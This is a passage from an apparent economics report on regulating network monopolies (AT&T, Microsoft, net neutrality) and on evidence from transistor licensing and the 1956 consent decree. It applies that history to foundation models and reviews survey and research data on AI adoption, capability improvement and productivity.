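The FCC also exempted data services from the per-minute charges that long-distance companies paid to use local networks. At 3 cents a minute, a customer who spent an hour a day online would have cost an internet provider an extra $54 a month. In *Where Internet Service Providers and Telephone Companies Compete*, Cannon describes this exemption and concludes that the Computer Inquiries certainly contributed to the internet's success. That is plausible, but the inquiries coincided with cheap personal computers and flat-rate local calls, and one country's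 history is not enough to separate their effects.

Customers also gained the right to connect their own equipment. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, had long banned devices it did not supply. The FCC ruled against this ban in its 1968 Carterfone decision, which concerned a device that linked two-way radios to the telephone network. AT&T then made customers connect other firms' equipment through a protective device of its own, which added to the cost of buying from those firms. The FCC replaced this requirement with technical standards and a register of approved equipment. According to History of Computer Communications, the courts had upheld the new system by the end of 1977, and AT&T had to certify its own products too. Modem makers could then have their products connected without AT&T's consent if they passed a test.

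### Breaking up AT&T and sharing local networks

Long-distance rivals such as MCI needed AT&T's local lines to reach their customers. AT&T could give them poor connections, and regulators found this hard to police. In 1974 the Justice Department sued to break up AT&T. According to History of Computer Communications, AT&T replied that a 1956 antitrust settlement had already approved its structure and that the FCC was dealing with the same issues.

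The two sides settled in 1982. On 1 January 1984 AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven regional firms, and kept its long-distance and manufacturing businesses. The regional firms had to give every long-distance company equal connections. Since they could not sell most long-distance service themselves, they had little reason to favour one company over another.

AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% in 1984 to around half by the mid-1990s. Prices fell too, partly because of competition and partly because the FCC cut the charges that long-distance companies paid for local connections and moved part of the cost onto customers' monthly bills. The break-up left the local monopolies in place under new owners.

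Congress tried to open the local telephone networks with the Telecommunications Act of 1996. *Federal Telecommunications Law* (Reams and Manz, 1997) describes the act as opening competition between local, long-distance and cable companies. One of its main tools was unbundling, which required the established local companies to lease parts of their networks to rivals. The FCC based the lease price on what an efficient network would cost to build with current technology, which was often less than the companies had spent.

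Requiring a network owner to lease to rivals at cost can discourage investments that might fail. Suppose an upgrade costs 100 and has an even chance of earning 240 or nothing. It earns 120 on average, so it is worth building. If rivals can lease a successful upgrade at cost, and competition cuts the owner's revenue from it to 100, the average falls to 50 and the owner does not build. A higher lease price would solve this, but the regulator would have to know the chance of failure in advance to set it. If the price is too high, rivals have to duplicate the network or stay out.

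The established companies challenged the rules in court for eight years. After losing in court in 2004, the FCC stopped requiring them to lease out a complete local service, which many rivals had relied on. Most lasting competition for American local telephone companies came from cable and mobile firms with their own networks. Unbundling did more for broadband competition in some other countries, such as France and Japan, than it did in the United States.

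### The Microsoft case

In 1998 the Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft, whose Windows operating system ran on more than 90% of personal computers. Software companies wrote for Windows because it had the most users, and people bought Windows because it had the most software. Netscape's browser threatened this position because programs written to run in a browser might work on any computer. Microsoft built its own browser into Windows and pressured computer makers and internet providers not to promote Netscape's.

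A trial judge ordered Microsoft to split into two companies. In 2001 an appeals court agreed that Microsoft had protected its monopoly illegally but overturned the split. Under the settlement that followed, Microsoft had to publish the technical details that other companies needed to make their software work with Windows, and it could not punish computer makers for installing rival products. Court supervision lasted until 2011.

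Netscape never recovered, and Windows kept most of the personal computer market. The main challenge to Microsoft came from web services and smartphones. Some people think the antitrust case gave companies such as Google room to grow, because Microsoft was afraid to repeat the tactics it had used against Netscape. That may be true, but it rests on guesses about what Microsoft would otherwise have done.

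### Net neutrality

Net neutrality rules stop internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites and apps. In the United States, their legality has depended on a distinction much like the one in Computer II. Under the 1996 Act, a "telecommunications service" carries information unchanged, and its provider is a common carrier, which must serve customers on fair terms. An "information service" does more with the information, and the FCC cannot treat its provider as a common carrier.

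The FCC classified broadband as a telecommunications service in 2015, an information service in 2018, and a telecommunications service again in 2024. Courts upheld the 2015 and 2018 decisions because at the time they deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024. In January 2025, the Sixth Circuit held in *Wireless Internet Serv. Providers Ass'n v. FCC* that broadband is an information service, so the FCC had no authority to issue its 2024 rules. The law firm Perkins Coie notes that those rules had never taken effect, so the ruling changed nothing for customers at the time.

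Supporters of the federal net neutrality rules decided not to appeal the Sixth Circuit's ruling, and Communications Daily's *Net Neutrality Advocates Saw Risks in Challenging 6th Circuit Ruling* (2025) reports that they saw risks in an appeal. Public Knowledge, which campaigns for such rules, reports in *After the Sixth Circuit, What’s Next for Broadband Oversight?* that California, Washington, Oregon and Vermont still have net neutrality laws. California's law may affect customers elsewhere, because most large providers operate there and may find it easier to follow one set of rules. Many providers still faced state rules, so it is hard to learn much from how they have behaved without federal ones.

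Federal broadband grants now put pressure on state net neutrality laws. In November 2026 California accepted $1.4 billion in federal money to bring broadband to 270,000 people. The grant terms require states to stop enforcing net neutrality and any rules that affect broadband prices, according to *California accepts big broadband money from Trump* (Johnson, 2026). *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026) puts the length of that ban at 14 years. California told the Commerce Department that the terms were vague and did not override state law. Federal officials gave this little weight, according to *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026). There is no federal net neutrality rule, and whether California can still enforce its own is in dispute.

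### What made the rules workable

Electricity was unusually well suited to regulation by commission. The wires were local and could not move, so a state could give one company a territory and hold it responsible for serving everyone there. A kilowatt-hour was the same product whoever generated it, so commissions could divide a company's costs by its sales and get a meaningful price. Officials could measure voltage and count power cuts, so a company could not easily meet a price limit by quietly making its service worse. Because plants lasted for decades, a rate base was still roughly accurate when a slow hearing ended. The method worked less well in the 1970s, when costs began to change faster than commissions could act.

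Regulators needed less information to write rules about connection than rules about price. To let customers attach their own telephones, the FCC needed a standard plug and electrical limits that a laboratory could test. Computer II depended on a clear distinction between carrying data and processing it, which existed as long as one company supplied the telephone line and another ran the computer at the end of it. The AT&T settlement could separate local from long-distance service because the two met at identifiable points in the network. The lines to be leased under unbundling were equally identifiable, but regulators also had to set a price for equipment whose cost was changing quickly, and the companies fought over that price for years.

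Compliance with net neutrality rules is partly measurable, since engineers can detect a blocked or slowed website. The rules failed in court over the legal classification of internet access. Of the regulated products, Windows was the hardest to define and measure, because it had no territory or standard unit and Microsoft could change how it worked with each new version. Under the Microsoft settlement, officials had to keep checking whether the published technical details were complete. By the time their supervision ended, much of the competition had moved to phones.

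## Natural experiments in opening a technology to others

So much changed while regulators were opening AT&T's network that economists cannot isolate the effect of any one rule. Two events in the 1950s come closer to a natural experiment. In 1952 AT&T began licensing the transistor for a standard fee and teaching licensees how to make it. In 1956 a court settlement forced it to license all its existing patents for free. AT&T kept its telephone monopoly throughout, so economists can study the effect of access without the industry's structure changing at the same time.

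### Licensing the transistor

A transistor switches or amplifies electric current, which almost every electrical device needs to do. Researchers at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, made the first one in 1947. The government sued to break up AT&T in 1949, and the company's managers did not want to draw attention to its market power by charging high fees for transistor licences. Some of its engineers also hoped to learn from what other companies did with the device.

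In April 1952 more than 100 people from almost 40 companies attended a nine-day symposium on how transistors work and how to manufacture them. Over 30 companies then took out licences, each paying a $25,000 advance on royalties, about $245,000 in today's money. At the 2% royalty that AT&T charged from 1953, the advance covered the first $1.25 million of transistor sales. Jack Kilby, who later co-invented the integrated circuit, attended for his employer. Sony, then a struggling young company, got a licence and later sold over 1.5 million of its pocket radios.

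These successes might have happened anyway. In *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021) estimate the effect of AT&T's decision from patent citations. Patents cite the earlier patents they build on, so citations give a rough count of follow-on inventions. They matched 72 of AT&T's transistor patents with other companies' patents that had the same publication year, technology class and number of citations before 1952, then compared how citations to the two groups changed. If citations to both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, the difference is the effect of the licensing and teaching.

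From 1953, a control patent received about 0.15 citations a year from other companies. The transistor patents received about 0.20 more a year, a rise of roughly 135%. With so few patents, the data are compatible with any rise between about 60% and 210%.

A bigger worry is that the transistor had no close equivalent. The most cited control patents include one for a television and one for a fuel-injection spark plug. If engineers would have rushed to work on transistors even without the licences, the matched comparison overstates the effect of licensing. Nagler and colleagues therefore also looked at IBM, RCA and General Electric, which already had rights to AT&T's patents. The new licences changed little for these three companies, but any general rush would have raised their citations too, and their citations did rise somewhat. Measured against these companies, the effect of licensing is about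 half to three fifths of the main estimate, which is still large.

### How much teaching and price mattered

Firms that sent staff to the symposia increased their citations by about six times the control average, while other firms roughly doubled theirs. But few firms attended, so two thirds of the total rise came from firms that did not. AT&T had also published the course material in books, which engineers called "Ma Bell's cookbook", so firms that did not attend could still get some of the know-how.

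The firms that attended AT&T's course had chosen to come or been selected by AT&T, and keen firms would probably have invented more than others even without it. Nagler and colleagues think both the licences and the teaching mattered, but they cannot fully separate their effects. AT&T offered both, so nobody knows what the licences would have achieved without any teaching.

In 1956 the transistor royalty fell from 2% to zero, and citations did not rise further. Nagler and colleagues infer that access mattered more than the exact royalty. This is a narrow test, because abolishing a 2% royalty saves a manufacturer only ten cents on a $5 transistor. The larger cut, from 5% to 2%, came in 1953, just as the measured rise in citations began, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the licensing. A high royalty might still have held the technology back.

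### The 1956 consent decree

Under compulsory licensing, a court or an authority makes a patent owner let others use its inventions, either free or at a reasonable price. In its 1949 lawsuit against AT&T, the government originally sought to go further by separating the company from Western Electric, its manufacturing arm, and splitting Western Electric into three competing companies. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for research, lobbied for AT&T, and the consent decree of January 1956 left the company whole. The decree made 7,820 patents (1.3% of all unexpired US patents) free to use and barred AT&T from every business except telecommunications.

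*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) used the same matching method on a much larger scale, comparing 4,533 AT&T patents from before the lawsuit with 70,180 control patents. Citations to the two groups were similar from 1949 to 1954. They diverged in 1955, after AT&T had offered compulsory licensing to settle the lawsuit, and converged again around 1960, when the average patent in the sample expired.

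Without the decree, each AT&T patent would have received about 0.115 citations a year from other companies between 1955 and 1960. The decree added about 0.020, a rise of 17%. General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, which the decree excluded because they already had rights to the patents, did not cite them more than before, so a general boom in electronics is unlikely to explain the rise.

The 17% figure comes from the working paper. The abstract of the published article, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020), reports a lasting increase but gives no percentage. Nagler and colleagues also get about 17% when they repeat the analysis without the transistor patents. But *Antitrust, Patents, and Cumulative Innovation*, which studies the same decree, estimates a 7% increase, so the estimate seems to depend on the method. The American Economic Association's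 *Antitrust and innovation* (2021) values the additional patents at up to $5.8 billion. This is an upper limit because the calculation assumes that nobody would have made these inventions without free access.

Young and small firms and individual inventors produced about 70% of the rise in citations, although they accounted for only about a third of citations to AT&T's patents. Their citations rose by 32%, compared with 6% for everyone else. Before the decree, AT&T had preferred to trade its patents for other companies' patents, and new firms had few to offer. The transistor study gives less support to the idea that opening a technology mainly helps newcomers. Nagler and colleagues describe the contribution of young and small firms as disproportionate, but in their main results these firms account for 30% of the rise and 44% of citations to the control patents.

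The two studies also differ in how far the effects spread. These percentages follow from the estimates of Nagler and colleagues:

| Where the follow-on patents were | Transistor patents, from 1953 | AT&T's other patents, from 1956 |
|---|---|---|
| All fields | +136% | +17% |
| Same field as the AT&T patent | +156% | +30% |
| Other fields | +117% | +5% (could be zero) |

Opening the transistor patents led to inventions in many fields, as the theory of general-purpose technologies predicts, while opening AT&T's ordinary patents mostly helped people working on similar technologies. Nagler and colleagues conclude that a patent on a general-purpose technology may do more harm than other patents if its owner does not license it. That is plausible, but the two events also differed in other ways. The transistor licences came with an extensive course, and the transistor patents had almost ten years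 left to run in 1952, while the older patents in the 1956 study had about four.

Results for other kinds of patent vary widely. Watzinger and colleagues cite research that found a 50% rise in citations after courts struck down disputed patents, and other research that found no effect for gene patents.

### No gain in telecommunications

The lawsuit was about telephone equipment, but almost all the extra citations came from patents outside telecommunications. The transistor licences had not increased follow-on invention in telecommunications either.

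Watzinger and colleagues attribute this to foreclosure. AT&T's local telephone companies bought their equipment from Western Electric, which made more than 90% of the country's supply, and AT&T banned other firms' devices from its network. Rivals could now use AT&T's patents for free, but they had almost no one to sell to. One witness told Congress that permission to manufacture was "rather a useless thing" without a market for the product.

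This explanation assumes that free patents would otherwise have helped telecommunications as much as other industries. If the field had run out of ideas, the result would look the same. But AT&T's own telecommunications patenting did not slow. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) also estimates that telecommunications patenting rose by 19% after the 1984 break-up.

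The finding of no gain applies to inventions that cited AT&T's patents. Watzinger and colleagues also counted all patents, including those that didn't cite AT&T, in narrow technology categories that contained a freed patent. Five years after the decree, patenting in these categories was about 25% ahead of similar ones, and it rose slightly even in telecommunications. But the gap began to widen in 1953, before AT&T offered to settle, so the decree can't explain all of it.

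Together, the studies suggest that access to a general-purpose technology, along with help in using it, can spread invention to many industries where the owner does not compete, but that it does not restore competition in a market where the owner still decides who can reach the customers.

### From patents to models

A patent publicly describes how an invention works, and a licence gives permission to use it. Developers of foundation models rely mainly on secrecy, and a customer who uses a model through an interface does not see its parameters or learn how the developer trained it. Free patent licences would therefore change little. A comparable remedy would have to make developers share what they now keep secret, which is a much bigger demand.

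Using a model through an interface is more like buying transistors than holding a licence to make them. A company that bought transistors could design a better radio, and a hospital that pays for access to a model can find better ways to handle its records. Neither buyer can make the component or sell a competing version, and the supplier can change its terms. The Bell studies measure the effect of a right to use the technology itself, so they offer little guidance on how much access through an interface supports invention.

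Releasing a model's weights (its trained parameters) is closer to licensing. Other firms can run the model on their own computers, adapt it and, if its terms allow, sell the result. But, as the Llama leak showed, weights alone do not let outsiders train the next model, whereas companies at the 1952 symposium learned how to manufacture transistors. A closer equivalent of AT&T's programme would also include the training methods, the data and engineers willing to explain them.

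The result for telecommunications carries over where a developer also controls access to customers. Programmers can buy programming tools from anyone, so access to a good model could help a rival of Anthropic's Claude Code a great deal. But if an AI assistant needs a place in a web browser or search engine whose owner has its own assistant, it could get the technology for free and still not reach enough customers, like a telephone maker in 1956.

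Patent citations also measure invention rather than public benefit. A radio that nobody bought might add one citation, the same as a radio that sold millions. As Nagler and colleagues acknowledge, citations don't show whether an invention depended on the licence or would have come a few years later without it. They would be an even poorer measure for foundation models, since much of the co-invention is new software and working routines that people seldom patent. They also leave out harm, such as the misuse of a model whose weights anyone can copy.

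### The incentive to keep inventing

The 1956 decree let other companies use, for free, inventions that AT&T had already paid for. AT&T could still charge reasonable royalties on later inventions, and its rates stayed much the same. Watzinger and colleagues find that AT&T kept filing almost as many patents as they would have expected without the decree. The staff of Bell Labs grew from 6,000 in 1950 to 12,000 in 1960. AT&T built less on its own freed patents, but the drop was less than a third of the gain among other companies. It also shifted its research towards telecommunications, the only business it could still enter.

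The AT&T case is weak evidence that compulsory licensing is harmless to innovation. AT&T was a regulated monopoly with a steady income from telephone calls, so losing patent royalties gave it little reason to cut research. A foundation model developer that depends on selling access to its models would lose much more if it had to give the models away, and it has to pay for a new generation of them every year or so. An order that covered only existing models would cost the developer less, but those models would go out of date much faster than AT&T's patents did.

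Only patents published before the decree's cut-off date became free. From early 1955, AT&T's pending patents took longer to be published than similar ones from other companies, and Watzinger and colleagues think AT&T was deliberately delaying them. A model developer that expected a similar order could hold back its best model until the deadline had passed.

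## Measurements of use, improvement and new applications

It took years for patent citations to show how other industries had used the transistor. For foundation models, economists have looked for quicker measures of the three parts of the definition of a general-purpose technology: wide use, continuing improvement, and invention by users. Wide use has the most data, but those data are also the most confusing, because published rates of AI use in business range from about 20% to nearly 90%.

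### Tasks that models could speed up

The first well-known estimates measured potential use. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) used the tasks listed for each occupation in O\*NET, a US Labor Department database. Human judges and a language model assessed whether access to a language model would at least halve the time each task takes without lowering the quality. A task was directly exposed if a chat window was enough to achieve this, and indirectly exposed if somebody would first have to build software around the model, for example to search a company's own files.

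About 15% of tasks were directly exposed. Adding the indirectly exposed ones raised the share to between 47% and 56%, so most of the potential depended on software that did not yet exist. With each indirectly exposed task counted as half, about 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half. This weighting can greatly change a job's score. If three of a job's 20 tasks need only a chat window and six need extra software, its score is 15%, 30% or 45%, depending on whether the software tasks count for nothing, half or in full.

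Eloundou and colleagues warned that technical feasibility does not guarantee higher productivity, and that exposure does not show whether AI would help a worker or replace one. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) says that later writers have often left out these warnings, and that the scores describe a model from early 2023. Some tasks that once needed special software may now need only a general-purpose agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step jobs with little supervision.

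### Counting the businesses that use AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 businesses, most of them very small, like American businesses in general. In September 2023, 3.7% had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. By late 2025 about 10% had (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The Bureau then widened the question to cover any business function. With the new wording, the rate rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a summary of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied.

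Allen (2026) shows in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, that the new wording raised reported use by 47% in professional services and 159% in manufacturing. Manufacturers were apparently using AI mostly in the office, which the earlier question missed because it asked about producing goods. Since 19 October 2026, the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI" because of an executive order that Willison (2026) describes in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. This change may cause another break in the series.

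Official figures for AI use have also risen fast in other countries. OECD (2026) data show the share of firms using AI rising from 8.7% in 2023 to 14.2% in 2024 and 20.2% in 2025. Eurostat's figure for EU businesses with at least ten employees rose from 13.5% in 2024 to 20% in 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). Finland is well ahead of both averages. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports a rise of 17 percentage points in a single year.

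The highest adoption rates come from other kinds of sample. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses pay for AI, but its data cover only customers of one payments company, Ramp. In *AI adoption in 2026*, the investor Benaich (2026) compares this figure with a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, in which over a third of respondents worked at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

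| Who was counted | What counted as use | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | October 2026 | 24.6% |
| EU businesses with at least ten employees | Any AI technology | 2025 | 20% |
| Ramp's US customers | A payment for an AI product that month | September 2026 | 55.9% |
| Firms in the four-country executive survey | Any current use of AI | Winter 2025–26 | 69% |
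| Organisations in McKinsey's survey | Regular use in at least one function | Mid-2026 | Nearly 90% |
| US workers | Generative AI at work | November 2025 | 41% |

Several of these figures could be right at once. Suppose 99 firms have ten workers each and one has 1,000. If the large firm and 20 of the small ones use AI, 21% of firms use it, but 60% of workers are employed at a firm that does. If half of those workers use it themselves, 30% of all workers do.

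Allen thinks differences of this kind probably explain much of the gap between the Census rate of 18% at the end of 2025 and an Atlanta Fed survey of executives, which implied that 78% of workers were at firms using AI. But when Census economists weighted their survey by employment, the rate rose only to 32% (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*), so weighting accounts for 14 of the 60 percentage points. Executives may know of uses that the person filling in the Census form does not, or they may feel some pressure to report them. The Census figure also has a weakness, since only about 10% of businesses responded during the period that Bonney and colleagues studied.

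In every survey, large firms are more likely than small ones to use AI. In the Census averages that Willison charted up to October 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21–24% in each size group below 50 employees. By this count, American industries should be well past the 15% adoption rate at which concentration peaks in Firooz and colleagues' model, provided that "use" means as much at a small firm as at a large one.

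### Trying a tool and rebuilding work around it

Most surveys of AI use count any user, however limited the use. By that measure, the mill that ran 1,200 looms from one electric motor through its old shafts would have counted as an electricity user. In Allen's figures for November 2025, 41% of American workers used generative AI at work, but only 12% had used it daily in the previous week. More than two thirds of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI regularly, yet use averaged 1.5 hours a week, or less than 4% of a 40-hour week.

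The Census Bureau asked about 15 business functions, such as finance, marketing and human resources. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer. Sales and marketing was the most common, at 52% of these firms, while production, distribution and sourcing were the least common. Two thirds of the firms using AI said it only assisted with tasks people were already doing. Among firms that had handed tasks over to AI, 71% had done so for only a small number. Firms seem to be adding AI to their existing work rather than reorganizing around it, much as factories first connected electric motors to their existing shafts.

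Workers used AI for their tasks at 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function, so some employees have adopted AI before their employers. The two kinds of use seem to have different effects. Firms that used AI in more functions and had spent money on changing their operations were more likely to report that AI had reduced employment. After Bonney and colleagues controlled for this, use by individual workers was not significantly linked to job cuts. Firms with broader use also reported better commercial performance, although successful firms may have more money to spend on AI.

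AI companies' records show what people type, so they don't depend on users' memories. Researchers at Anthropic matched millions of conversations with Claude to about 3,500 O\*NET tasks. According to Baily and colleagues, occupational groups with 87.6% of American employment had shares of the conversations that were roughly equal to or below their shares of employment. Heavy use was therefore concentrated in the remaining groups, chiefly programmers and scientists, which employ about an eighth of workers.

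A later study of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for companies, emphasised how widely use was spread instead. It sorted 8.7 million messages from 973 organisations into 60 kinds of task. No single application dominated, according to the researchers quoted by TechInformed, though engineers used it more for debugging and accountants more for tax. The two findings are compatible because people can try many kinds of task even if a few occupations account for most of the use. Neither set of records can show whether the answers changed how an organisation works.

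### Measuring improvement

Continuing improvement is the least disputed of the three features. One widely used measure comes from METR, a research group that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then finds how long a task takes them when a model succeeds at it half the time. In a 2025 study, it found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached roughly an hour. At that pace, it would reach about a working day by late 2026.

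Somebody still has to check everything done by a model that succeeds half the time. When METR required success on 80% of attempts instead of 50%, the length of tasks that models could complete fell to about a fifth. A company deciding whether to reorganise around AI probably cares more about the 80% figure, and may want an even stricter one.

Baily and colleagues also look at costs because, they stress, better test scores raise productivity only if they are worth more than they cost. By one estimate they cite, algorithmic advances halved the cost of training a comparable model about every eight months up to 2024. Hardware also became cheaper. A $349 graphics chip performed 0.3 trillion operations a second in 2007, and a $299 one performed 15.1 trillion in 2024, so the price of each operation fell by a factor of nearly 60. Developers have passed some of these savings on to customers. But improvement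 can delay adoption, because a firm that waits a year may get a better model for less money.

### Signs of new applications

Invention by users is the hardest of the three features to observe. In a 2023 study, Avi Goldfarb, Bledi Taska and Florenta Teodoridis looked for it in online job advertisements. They reasoned that many industries should seek people skilled in a general-purpose technology, including for research jobs. Machine learning and related data-science tools were more likely to qualify as general-purpose than the other emerging technologies they examined.

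The job advertisements they studied predate ChatGPT, and the method may work less well for foundation models because an accountant can use a chatbot without any skill that an employer would list. Demand for AI skills in advertisements also remains uneven across sectors. Baily and colleagues report that in May 2026, 31% of postings in the information sector mentioned AI skills, compared with 7% across all sectors.

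Patents are limited evidence of new applications. Baily and colleagues point out that AI-related patenting in the United States rose by about half from 2018 to 2019 and then stayed at that level. The rise therefore came before ChatGPT's release in 2022. Patents in language, vision and speech have risen further, which fits the growth of generative AI better. But an AI patent may protect an advance in AI itself, whereas the theory of general-purpose technologies is about what hospitals, banks and factories invent once they have AI.

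The most direct evidence comes from programming. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) studied public Python code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The researchers trained a classifier to recognize AI-written code, using pairs of functions, or small units of code. One function in each pair was written by a person before capable AI tools existed. To produce the other, one language model described the human-written function in English, and a second wrote a new function from the description. The researchers then ran the classifier on 31 million functions.

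By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 30% of new Python functions by contributors in the United States, 24% in Germany and 12% in China. Newcomers to GitHub used it for 41% of their code and the most experienced programmers for 28%. In comparisons of the same programmers over time, a 30% share of AI-written code was associated with 2.4% more commits (the batches of changes that programmers submit).

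Daniotti and colleagues also looked at libraries, ready-made packages of code that programmers build on. At the same level of AI use, programmers brought in 2.2% more new libraries and 3.5% more new combinations of libraries. Some of the combinations were new to everyone on GitHub, not just to the programmer. This is close to what innovational complementarity predicts, since a better general technology accompanied more experiments in its use. The effects are small, though, and the researchers acknowledge that their design is not ideal for establishing causes. Starting an unfamiliar project, for example, may lead a programmer to use both AI and new libraries. The data also end before agents became common.

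Researchers who have assembled the evidence lean towards calling generative AI a general-purpose technology. Calvino and colleagues think it appears to have all three features of one, although productivity gains may take time and will depend on policy. Baily and colleagues reach a similar view, but their wording has become slightly more cautious. In their 2025 paper they wrote that they "show" generative AI has these features, while in the abstract of the 2026 revision they call the evidence "suggestive". Their examples of new applications include ChatGPT itself, programming assistants and software that connects AI to robots. Model developers and chip makers built several of these, so they are weaker evidence of invention by users than products built by a bank or hospital would be.

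Baily and colleagues also ask whether generative AI is an invention that speeds up invention, like the microscope. They consider four ways it could help researchers:

- It can improve observation, for instance by filling in damaged parts of an image in a way that fits the physics of the object.
- It can analyse material that used to be hard to measure, such as the attitudes expressed in millions of documents.
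- It can help with communication, including grant applications and reviews of earlier work, if checking its drafts does not take too long.
- It can change how researchers organise their work, for example by letting them test a drug on a computer model of a patient before a trial.

Faster research matters because its effects compound. Suppose that research raises productivity by 1% a year and AI makes research a fifth more effective, so that growth rises to 1.2%. After 20 years, productivity is about 4% higher than it would have been, and the gap is still widening. The gap from an invention like the light bulb stops widening once everybody has one. This assumes that discoveries do not become harder to make.

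### Doubts about the label

Some economists thought AI did not fit the definition, or not yet. In 2021 Ekaterina Prytkova and Simone Vannuccini argued that AI looked more like a large technical system, a term historians use for systems such as railways and power grids, whose many parts have to develop together. On this view, calling AI a single technology hides how much it depends on chips, data and computing networks.

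Later events support describing foundation models as a large technical system, but not the claim that this distinguishes them from general-purpose technologies, since electricity was both. The enormous spending on data centres and the complex network of suppliers that Cen and colleagues mapped closely resemble a large technical system. But a small business can now rent a general model without owning any of that system, and the surveys show users in every industry. For regulation, the useful part of the argument is that a shortage or a monopoly in one component can hold back everything else.

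In 2024, Bresnahan expressed doubt about the further innovations that AI would need in most sectors. He observed that AI adoption had occurred mostly where it required little complementary innovation, such as at companies that had been digital from the start.

AI has since spread well beyond such companies. According to Kent Applied, use in American health care and social assistance was 27.6% in early October 2026, above the national rate. Across the OECD in 2025, the number of firms using AI grew fastest in accommodation and food services and in construction, by around 60% in each, though from low rates. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that use in retail was still 14% in May 2026, compared with almost 40% in the information sector.

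Measures of how deeply firms use AI give Bresnahan more support. A restaurant that uses a chatbot to write advertisements counts as a user but has not invented anything that builds on AI. As long as most firms limit AI to a few functions and rarely use it in production, his condition looks only partly met. Agents that can carry out a whole procedure may be one of the innovations he had in mind.

### Effects on productivity

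Experiments on single tasks have often found large gains. In studies that Baily and colleagues review, call-centre workers with an AI assistant became 14% more productive, and programmers with GitHub Copilot finished a set task 56% faster. Gains have been much less evident in company results. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89% of executives reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported none on employment. According to Tabarrok, the Census Bureau similarly found that 95.7% of businesses reported no change in employment from AI in the winter of 2025–26, with the rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases.

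In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas attributes part of the gap to the tasks that AI does not speed up. Suppose a programmer spends 40% of the week writing code and AI doubles the speed of that work. This frees a fifth of the week. If the programmer can spread the extra time over all parts of the job, output rises by 25%. But if every change still has to wait for a colleague's review, output may not rise at all until the firm changes how it does reviews.

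Some evidence suggests that AI brings gains. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, summarised by Benaich, 37% of respondents credited AI with some positive effect on operating profit. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), written for the European association of chambers of commerce, finds that labour productivity and AI adoption rose together between 2021 and 2025. The link was strongest for image recognition and process automation, which most people do not associate with chatbots. Yotzov and colleagues find that firms that are already more productive are more likely to use AI, so the direction of causation is uncertain.

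The executives expect much more over the next three years. On average they forecast that AI will raise productivity by 1.4%, with output 0.8% higher and employment 0.7% lower. About half of the expected productivity gain therefore comes from employing fewer people. American executives forecast a productivity gain of 2.25%. American employees, surveyed separately, expect AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5% over the same period.

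Effects on whole economies are harder to estimate. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu used exposure scores to make a widely cited estimate of AI's effect on productivity. He took about 20% of tasks, by value, as exposed to AI, and assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI in 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. If AI lowers the cost of each of these tasks by about 14.4%, total factor productivity rises by 0.046 × 0.144, or roughly 0.66%, over the decade. Each number is open to dispute, and models have become far more capable since. The method also counts only savings on existing tasks and leaves out gains from reorganising them, which were most of what mattered in electrification.

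The gains estimated in the programming study are too small to detect in national statistics, even though programming was the occupation that had adopted AI most heavily. American employers spend roughly $400–600 billion a year on wages for coding. A 2.4% gain on that is worth $9.6–14.4 billion, or at most 0.05% of the American economy in 2024. Using the larger gains from experiments, Daniotti and colleagues estimate up to $96 billion, which is only about 0.3%. Ordinary revisions to national accounts would hide an effect of that size.

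Baily and colleagues add that any boost may be hard to recognise. Earlier kinds of machine learning already contribute to productivity growth, but their effect may be fading, and generative AI would have to replace that contribution before growth rose above its recent trend. They expect a noteworthy gain but think its size and timing could vary widely.

### How fast organisations can change

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that AI will transform the economy over decades. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. Methods can advance in months, but adoption takes longer because people have to learn what a product is good for, organisations have to change their routines, and laws may have to change. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, they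 expect and want adoption to be slow.

Narayanan and Kapoor also give little weight to high rates of use. They pointed out that although one early survey found that about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, this amounted to only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. More than a year later, the executives' average of 1.5 hours a week was only slightly above that range, even though they had unusual freedom to choose their tools.

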